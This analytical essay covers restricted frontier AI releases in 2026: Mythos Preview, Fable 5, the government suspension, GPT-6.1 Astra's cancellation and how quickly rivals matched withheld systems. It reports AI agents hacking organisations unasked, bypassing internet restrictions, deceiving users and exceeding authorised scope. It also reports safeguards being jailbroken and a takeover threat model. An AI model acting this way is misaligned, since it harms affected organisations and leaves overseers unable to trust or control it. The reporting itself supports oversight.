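These figures leave out most of what the model flagged. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports a total of 23,019 possible flaws by late May, of which Anthropic estimated that 6,202 were of high or critical severity. Five months into the project, the security company VulnCheck calculated that only 9.8% of the findings had reached a maintainer, because people still had to check each one, report it and coordinate a fix.

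The security expert Bruce Schneier was suspicious of the low number of patches and complained, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic had a good reason for some of this secrecy, since publishing an unpatched flaw shows attackers where to look. By convention, researchers wait 90 days after finding a flaw, or about 45 days after a patch, before publishing it. Anthropic has since published details of flaws whose waiting period has ended, so outsiders can check at least some of its claims.

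Fable 5 came out 63 days after Mythos Preview was announced, so even a maintainer who learned of a flaw on the first day would still have been within the usual 90-day disclosure window. The large partners may have met Commey's condition that defenders be protected first, for their most important products. Open-source projects as a whole clearly had not, which made the safeguards on Fable 5 more important.

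### The British tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview in two ways. The first used capture-the-flag challenges, which OpenAI had also used to test gpt-oss. AISI had 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty, and averaged each model's results over several attempts. The hardest, called expert tasks, included analysing disguised malware and writing code to exploit memory errors. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

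Real attacks require many such steps in sequence, so AISI also built simulated networks. In one, called The Last Ones, the model starts without any passwords on a company network of about 20 machines and must reach a protected database. This takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best at the time, averaged 16.

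AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no defenders watching it and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore showed that Mythos Preview could attack a small, poorly protected company once someone had given it access to the network, but not whether it could attack a well-defended one.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon got nearly the same results. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* compares the two models on expert tasks and reports a slightly lower score for Mythos Preview than AISI's first report did. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

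| Test | Mythos Preview, first version | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert tasks | 68.6% | Not reported | 71.4% |
| 32-step attack on a company | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10, later given as 3 of 10 |
| Attack on an industrial control system | Not completed | 3 of 10 | Not completed |

The 2.8-point difference on expert tasks is within the margin of error. Ten attempts per model at the simulated attack also give only a rough measure. If the newer Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good, nine successes in 20 attempts would still split six to three, or more unevenly, over a third of the time. The newer version's success on the industrial system, which no other model had completed, is better evidence that it was ahead.

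### Did GPT-5.5 match Mythos Preview?

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which matched the first version of Mythos Preview, on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. But the partners in Project Glasswing had a stronger version, whose lead over GPT-5.5 depended on the task.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw in a program and writing an exploit that uses a known flaw to make the program do something its developers did not intend. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of them of exploit writing, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% confidence interval, 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI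 concluded that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits. Earlier comparisons had partly hidden this because some used a weaker version of Mythos Preview and others used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

The evidence on how well Mythos Preview finds flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This increase could reflect a better model, or just the large sums that Anthropic and its partners had begun spending on the search. Curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already examined closely, was a harder test. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. The model's more certain advantage was that it gave partners fewer false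 alarms to sort through, probably because it could check a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it.

OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards against malicious requests, whereas the partners used Mythos Preview for the kind of work those safeguards restrict. AISI's testers got past GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI then updated them, but AISI could not check the final version because of a configuration problem. The 23 April release therefore did not give careless criminals a full equivalent of Mythos Preview, though skilled ones may have got something close to its first version.

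From its release, GPT-5.5 was probably an adequate substitute for Mythos Preview in finding flaws, and older models may have been too. But no model available to the public in April could write exploits as well as the one Anthropic's partners had. AISI regarded these abilities as a by-product of general progress in programming, reasoning and working independently. If so, a developer cannot keep them scarce for long, because every rival that improves its general model will also make it better at hacking.

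### Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two products built on the same underlying model. It made Fable 5 available to everyone and limited Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to the Glasswing partners. Anthropic also planned to give selected biology researchers access to Mythos 5.

Fable 5's most important safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detected requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation by competitors. When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was told. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, to reduce the chance that a dangerous one would get through. They triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. However, they covered most biology and chemistry requests, so researchers in those fields lost much of Fable 5's benefit.

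Anthropic had invited outsiders to attack these safeguards before the launch. In more than 1,000 hours of attempts, they found no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, although AISI had made progress towards one. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' conversations for 30 days to investigate attacks, a change it admitted had drawbacks.

Anthropic withheld the general abilities of Mythos Preview for 63 days, until it released Fable 5, and continued to withhold the hacking abilities after that. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later pair of models divided the same way. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

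The safeguards are the best evidence that Anthropic's fear of misuse was sincere. It spent the delay working on the problem it had named in April, and doubled the number of researchers and engineers on it in the month before the launch. The Decoder raised another possibility, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone, and this may well have contributed. Mythos Preview cost partners more than twice as much per word as Fable 5 after their free use ran out, and Anthropic initially included Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks because it was unsure of its capacity. But Mythos 5 had the same price as Fable 5 and ran on the same model, so a shortage of chips cannot explain why Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to only a few customers.

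### The export-control order

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department, and calls it unprecedented. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes it as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

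The government had learned that researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details and that the finding was minor. It warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new frontier model releases. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law that set out a fair and open procedure.

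Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later supported this objection with tests. In the most serious example in Amazon's report, Fable 5 had shown how an attacker could exploit one flaw. Eight other models, including GPT-5.5 and the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The finding was therefore weak grounds for withdrawing Fable 5 by the standard of marginal risk. This is mainly Anthropic's account, and the company wanted to make the model available again. However, other researchers could repeat a test on publicly available models.

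Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models four days later. The order had taken Mythos 5 away from the defenders for whom Anthropic had reserved it, and foreign partners were still waiting on 30 June.

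Relations between the two sides were already poor. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Bove also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Anthropic had reasons to settle, including a planned stock-market listing that the threat of another shutdown could have damaged.

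As part of the settlement, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also proposed a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a method adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first measure.

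*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also intervened before a launch, asking OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. Unlike Baidu in 2023, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic faced a published licensing procedure. Anthropic received an emergency order and OpenAI a request, which gave developers little idea of what requirements a future model would have to meet.

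### The charge of marketing

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the industry, regarded the sequence as publicity. His *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, written when Fable 5 came out, described a routine of "scare, hype, release" that went back to GPT-2, whose announcement several of Anthropic's founders had helped write. Anthropic had called its model too dangerous, its valuation had risen, and two months later anyone could buy the model. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, had also complained of "fear-based marketing" by a competitor, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*, though OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages for similar reasons.

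Anthropic benefited from the announcement, which advertised the model's abilities to many of the world's largest software companies. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May. Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move". He also disputed the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and curl's experience offers some support for his view.

But AISI, which was not selling the model, found that it could complete an attack no earlier model had completed, and Epoch AI concluded that its abilities were more than hype. Marcus also says little about the safeguards, which he describes as guardrails that Anthropic "tacked" on. These safeguards blocked the abilities that Anthropic had called dangerous, and the company continued to withhold the version without them.

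Marcus's remark that the world had not ended proves little, because few people could use Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 is a better test of whether the alarm was justified. It was about as capable as the first version of Mythos Preview, and the public had been using it for nearly seven weeks without a catastrophe. This suggests that releasing that first version with similar safeguards would probably not have been disastrous. It is weaker evidence about releasing the stronger version without safeguards, which Anthropic had refused to do. The danger was therefore real, and Anthropic also profited from describing it. The evidence that its model was unique was weakest for its broadest claims, which were about finding flaws.

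### The case against delaying public release

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the summer of 2026, raises a different objection. It accepts that these models are dangerous but argues that delaying their public release can make matters worse. It points out that Anthropic had been using the first version of Mythos internally since 24 February, 42 days before the announcement and 105 days before Fable 5. During such a gap, the company works with a much stronger model than anyone outside can study.

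The essay is mainly concerned with an AI system taking control from humanity, or helping a few people to do so. Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to automate AI research, and the model builds a more capable successor. If the first model has harmful goals, it can pass them on. The successor might seize power only after its public release, but before then it could already be able to hide its goals, escape from the company or influence the decision to release it. A test just before release would therefore come too late. The essay favors intervening earlier, when the company first lets a model do its research.

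The author concludes from this that a company should not delay a public release unless it also slows development and internal use. Public access helps more people discover what a model can do, lets outside safety researchers study it, and spreads power beyond the company. Access for selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, provides only a small part of these benefits. The author is also wary of laws such as California's SB 53, which requires reporting before a public release, because such laws could delay the release without restricting internal use.

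The evaluation organisation METR had argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing a model before public release does little to stop someone from stealing it or an employee from misusing it. This supports stronger controls inside companies, but does not imply that they should release models sooner.

The author takes several replies seriously:

- Delay probably reduces misuse in the short term. The author doubts that it still helps after a year or more, because society might then face a sudden jump in public capabilities that it had not prepared for. Biological weapons may justify more caution than hacking, since defending against them is harder.
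- Other developers can use a public model to speed up their own research, or distil it. The author thinks this may be the greatest cost of releasing early, though one that safeguards might reduce.
- A delay in public release could be a first step towards delaying development itself. The author accepts this as a possible strategy, but wants people who support it to say so.

One reader replied that the obvious lesson was to delay development and internal use. That conclusion is compatible with the essay, but such a delay is much harder for a company while its rivals continue. The author is also far from confident that delaying public release does more harm than good.

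The author would have released Mythos soon after its training. That advice is hard to accept for hacking, because in April the model was well ahead at writing exploits, its safeguards were not ready, and maintainers had repaired few of the flaws it could find. The argument is stronger for the model's other abilities, including AI research, because the public had no access to them while Anthropic used the model every day. Fable 5 narrowed that gap without giving everyone the hacking tools, and more than 95% of its sessions ran without switching to the weaker model. Anthropic might have reached that compromise sooner if it had started on the safeguards earlier. The author would prefer a stricter order for models that can nearly automate AI research, in which a company releases each one publicly before using it to build the next.

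## Releases restricted, cancelled or postponed, August to December 2026

Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview mainly because people might misuse it. In summer 2026, developers also had to explain actions their models had taken without being asked. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta's Muse hacked another company during a misconfigured test, and Google disclosed in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. In the Hugging Face case, the agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei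 (2026), warned that more capable agents with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage.

The incidents affected products as well as training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that its product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work.

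### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 but gave only a small group of testers access to its strongest hacking abilities. It had rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, one level above the "High" rating it gave ChatGPT agent for biology in 2025. Selected organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days, but the public version refused advanced hacking requests. Anthropic had made a similar split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

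OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, in October. The new model wrote better, did more complex work without help and gave up less easily. On 28 September, OpenAI said it had dropped the launch because the model did not meet its standards for safety and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits what people want). Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task a user had authorised without asking, and sometimes used outside tools and services when doing so could be risky.

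Suppose someone asks an agent to find out why a website is slow, and the agent traces the fault to a database it has no permission to change. It should stop and ask. A model with the second failing might instead change the database using a password it had found in another file. If it also had the first failing, it might then report only that the website was now faster. The two failings are worse together because a user who leaves an agent to work alone for hours relies on its report to learn what it did.

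Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Jain also described a trade-off between making a model respect its limits and making it keep working when a task gets hard, both of which OpenAI wants. The persistence that made the model more useful may therefore have contributed to its overreach, though OpenAI was still investigating the causes.

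Journalists disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra or delayed it. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, treated it as a cancellation. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) used "drops" in its headline and "delayed" in its summary. The details favour cancellation, since OpenAI called off the October launch and, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, hoped to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model. Because OpenAI kept the base model, which is the expensive part, customers may eventually get much of the same system under another name.

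After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, GPT-6 Astra was still available. So were two other new models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which OpenAI had launched the week before the cancellation, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). OpenAI gave up an upgrade shortly before its annual developer conference, a much smaller loss than having no flagship to sell.

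OpenAI's explanation is more convincing than most because the company named specific faults and compared the model with one it was already selling. The explanation also fits the rule OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o episode in 2025, which allowed deception to block a launch. But OpenAI also had legal and political reasons to avoid releasing an agent that might exceed its instructions. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue agents, and Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June.

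OpenAI had also halted training of its most powerful models the week before, after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The company said the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case.

### Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini 4

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in mid-September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. These concerns are plausible, since Muse had hacked a company a few weeks earlier. But Zuckerberg mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and an example of voluntary restraint helped his argument.

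Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access at first, but Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that it rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google claimed that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an independent index of coding agents.

### What Anthropic postponed in November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for an American law on advanced AI and described what Anthropic had already done voluntarily. Four of its measures involved waiting:

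| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | Stop people from misusing them |
| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | During further testing | Strengthen monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining of the next model | From November to January, or later | Protect the weights and improve alignment |
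| Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training | Give people time to study it |

Only the first measure kept models from the public. Anthropic postponed some launches because it had found that its classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. It had used similar classifiers to make Fable 5 safe enough for general release. It was therefore still holding back these later models because people might misuse them, even after a summer of incidents that nobody had intended. Amodei tied the releases to better classifiers rather than a date, so the wait could be much shorter or longer than six weeks.

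Many reports confused the decision on releases with the six-week delay in pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage on releases but wrongly applies the six weeks to it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, makes the same mistake in the headline. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* distinguish between the two decisions.

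Delaying training could keep customers waiting longer than postponing a release, because Anthropic could release a postponed model soon after fixing its classifiers but still had to train a model whose training it had delayed. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the training delay did not affect the models already on sale. Anthropic had updated Mythos and Fable in the preceding months.

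### How Anthropic was using the six weeks

Amodei said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had led to the training delay. Rumours circulated that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat encryption, but the company had not confirmed them and some experts thought them exaggerated, so they are not good evidence against Amodei's account.

*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. They came mainly from the teams that make its models more capable. Anthropic had set up separate computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make the weights harder to steal. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and was replacing outside software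 with its own. Some of these details are specific enough for outsiders to check later.

Anthropic was revising the next model's training data and the simulated tasks it learns from to improve alignment. Before adopting major new training methods, it was also checking whether they would make a model harder to monitor. This work is easier to do before pretraining than after it, which is a good reason to delay the start of pretraining instead of the release.

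UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) cites a note in which Amodei admitted that smaller experiments were continuing during the delay and would recover some, but far from all, of the lost time. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also promised to extend the delay if Anthropic was not satisfied with its progress by January.

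This makes the delay a clearer signal than Anthropic's unannounced decision in 2022 to withhold the first Claude. If the company starts training in January without showing progress on security, observers can hold Amodei to his promise. But Anthropic will judge that progress itself. It had let outside evaluators, including METR, work inside the company, and they could make its judgment easier to check.

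### The 14-day wait

The fourth measure concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Anthropic already did this in a limited way, since Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems. Amodei said it would be dangerous for any company to attempt the full version, with no people involved. He thought existing models could not do it but that models might be able to soon.

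Under the new rule, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Safety research was exempt. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The wait would prevent the fastest possible loop, in which Anthropic uses a model to develop its successor as soon as the model's own training ends.

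Amodei wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and let a regulator extend it. Anthropic's trial was about a sixth to a quarter as long as the wait he wanted for everyone. He presented the trial as an experiment. A company that waited 90 days alone would fall behind rivals that did not wait.

The rule does not require Anthropic to release a model before using it for research. With general releases on hold, the company could spend months building a successor with a model the public had never used. *Beware delaying public deployment* describes a similar danger. Anthropic partly addressed this concern when it limited its own staff's use of one model, because that slowed internal use as well as public access.

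### The rise in Anthropic's share price

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, after raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The shares rose 15.9% on 30 November to close at $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to do serious damage.

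But other news that day may also have raised the share price. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that a broker, Yorkville Ives, recommended the shares in its first rating of them, and that MSCI, whose indexes many funds follow, added the company to one of them. The shares had also been recovering from a fall below their offer price of $83. One day's price is not enough to separate these causes, so the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay.

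Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argued that a company that slows down can spend less and has a clearer path to profit, because each new generation of models costs far more than the last. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of sacrifice. A company with a popular product can save money by waiting, at least while its rivals do not get far ahead, although an unlisted start-up that gives up its lead may lose its only advantage.

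### OpenAI's reply and Google's silence

On 18 November, OpenAI had published a new framework for managing the safety of its models. Within hours of Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people an AI system may become. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, OpenAI wanted the test to focus on whether people could still monitor what a model was doing.

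OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests to set the thresholds. Perplexity, the score on which GPT-2 had improved in 2019, measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. If a model gives the correct words in a passage the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). For a passage of two words with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing each time among four equally likely words.

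OpenAI began publishing its perplexity scores over time, although rivals could learn from them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. Perplexity also measures only how well a model predicts text, so it would not have revealed the conduct that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more capable than its predecessor.

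The post did not announce a new delay. OpenAI said its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that it was making safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed similar standards. Amodei wanted a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. Altman and Brockman did not say what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the shared rules.

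Anthropic and OpenAI looked beyond a private agreement partly because a court might treat rivals that agreed to slow down together as a cartel. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei was already asking for an exemption from American antitrust law in September, when Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to outside evaluators. OpenAI had also asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

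Google was the company most obviously missing from any such arrangement. It had released Neon less than two weeks before Amodei's essay, and one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, rejected the call to slow down. Nvidia sells the chips used to train new models and would lose orders if companies trained fewer of them.

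### Too little, or a rule for incumbents

Many safety campaigners wanted much more than a delay of six weeks in training and 14 days in research use. On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe laboratory.

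The blogger Zvi welcomed much of Amodei's proposed law but called Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate". He argued that by staying in the lead, the company pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster, while also encouraging them to adopt better safety practices. He wrote that Amodei had not explained why he believed Anthropic could build such systems safely, or how he would realise that it could not. In his view, outside evaluators had not received all the access the company had promised.

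METR's findings give some support to the view that the delay was small. A few weeks before the essay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the company kept up that pace for a year but made no progress for six weeks, the other 46 weeks would still bring about as much improvement as 92 weeks at the old pace. The delay may have reduced Anthropic's lead, as Amodei said, without making its progress slow by earlier standards.

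Other critics objected to the law that Amodei wanted. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argued that established companies with large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out. He added that Amodei had planned how to control AI but not how to control the officials who could switch it off. Comments under the posts by Amodei and OpenAI were mostly hostile, and one user accused both companies of seeking federal protection before they had to compete with Google, open-source developers or China.

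David Sacks, then an AI adviser to the White House, had already accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to win rules that favoured it. In October 2026, a draft bill that the company was promoting in Congress leaked, giving critics new material, and one of its lobbyists promised to revise it. The economist Alex Tabarrok was less suspicious, arguing that companies usually capture regulation slowly and out of public view, whereas people were debating AI openly and already distrusted the industry.

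The charge is somewhat persuasive because a legal waiting period would impose on Anthropic's rivals a burden that Anthropic had already partly accepted. But the rule would also restrict Anthropic, which relied heavily on its own models for research. Amodei wanted the law to cover only companies at or near the frontier, and left the exact boundary to a regulator. A high boundary would exempt start-ups such as Argil, while a low one could include the open-source developers and smaller laboratories that Le Pogam worried about.

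## How long rivals took to match what was withheld

A developer that delays a launch, as Anthropic did in November 2026, keeps a capability scarce only until somebody else offers it. Rivals took a median of about 109 days, or three and a half months, to match 14 systems that developers withheld between 2019 and 2026. The developers held those systems back for a median of about nine months.

| System | Announced | First comparable public rival | Matching time | Holding time | Main reason given |
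|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 14 February 2019 | Brown students' copy | 189 days | 264 days | Misuse |
| LaMDA (Google) | 18 May 2021 | ChatGPT | 561 days | Almost two years | Safety and fairness |
| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI) | 6 April 2022 | Midjourney | About 100 days | 175 days | Misuse |
| Imagen (Google) | 23 May 2022 | Stable Diffusion | 91 days | About 20 months | Training data, bias and misuse |
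| Imagen Video (Google) | Autumn 2022 | Runway's Gen-2 | Eight or nine months | More than two years | Misuse and training data |
| VALL-E (Microsoft) | January 2023 | ElevenLabs | Under a month | Never released | Impersonation |
| MusicLM (Google) | January 2023 | MusicGen | About five months | About four months | Copied music |
| GPT-4's image input (OpenAI) | 14 March 2023 | Bard | 121 days | 195 days | Pictures of people |
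| Ernie Bot (Baidu) | 16 March 2023 | ChatGPT | −106 days | 168 days | Government approval |
| Sora (OpenAI) | 15 February 2024 | Dream Machine | 118 days | 298 days | Cost and misinformation |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI) | 29 March 2024 | ElevenLabs | −431 days | At least 931 days | Misuse |
| GPT-4o's voice mode (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | Gemini Live | 92 days | 134 days | Safety and capacity |
| GPT-4o's image generation (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 303 days | 316 days | Safety and capacity |
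| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 16 days | 63 days, without its hacking abilities | Hacking |

The first Claude is not in the table because Anthropic never announced it. MusicLM is the only listed system that its developer opened to the public before a rival offered something comparable.

These figures count the first rival that could plausibly replace the withheld system. A stricter standard changes several of them:

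- GPT-2's matching time is 199 to 228 days if the rival must have at least as many parameters.
- DALL-E 2's is 138 days if the rival must be good at realistic pictures.
- Sora's is 137 days if only Runway's Gen-3 Alpha counts.
- Ernie Bot's is 168 days if the rival must be available in China.
- Mythos Preview's is 116 to 146 days if the rival must write exploits about as well.

Under a strict standard, which requires a rival to be as good as the withheld model, there is no firm date for when Imagen, VALL-E and Voice Engine were matched, because their first rivals probably fell short of them. The median time to match under this standard is roughly four and a half to six and a half months, depending on when somebody matched those three.

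The strict date for Mythos Preview comes from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, on a test that uses flaws in the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 built a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference could easily be due to chance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that attackers now had access to models with abilities like Mythos Preview's.

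On Epoch AI's broader index of hacking tests, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore have matched Mythos Preview at one important task without matching it overall.

### Three routes to a match

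A rival can offer a comparable system because it already had one, was developing one, or copied what the developer published. ElevenLabs, for example, already sold voice cloning when OpenAI announced Voice Engine.

Parallel work probably explains many of the other matches. OpenAI could hardly have built GPT-5.5 in the 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI took GPT-5.5's results as a sign that recent gains in hacking were not limited to one family of models. When two companies work in parallel, the matching time depends partly on when the first one announces its model. If OpenAI had shown Sora 30 days later, the matching time would have been 88 days instead of 118, although the public would have got a video generator on the same day.

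Developers can slow copying more than they can slow the other ways rivals match a model, by withholding code, data and details of the method. But withholding these also gives people a reason to make a copy, as it did with GPT-2.

### AlphaFold 3 and its copies

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins and how they fit together with other molecules, such as DNA and drugs. DeepMind published a paper on it in the journal *Nature* in May 2024 without the code, and let people use the model through a website. More than 1,000 scientists signed a protest letter, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN. Stephanie Wankowicz, a computational biologist, complained that researchers could neither test nor reproduce DeepMind's claims. By early June, some were planning to build fully accessible versions, as Callaway (2024) reported in *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?*

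| Date in 2024 | Developer and model | What others could use |
|---|---|---|
| May | Google DeepMind, AlphaFold 3 | A website |
| August | Baidu, HelixFold3 | Code and weights, for non-commercial use |
| October | Chai Discovery, Chai-1 | Weights and the code to run them, for any use |
| November | ByteDance, Protenix | Code and weights, for non-commercial use |
| 11 November | Google DeepMind, AlphaFold 3 | Code for non-commercial use, and weights on application |
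| November | MIT researchers, Boltz-1 | Code and weights, for any use |

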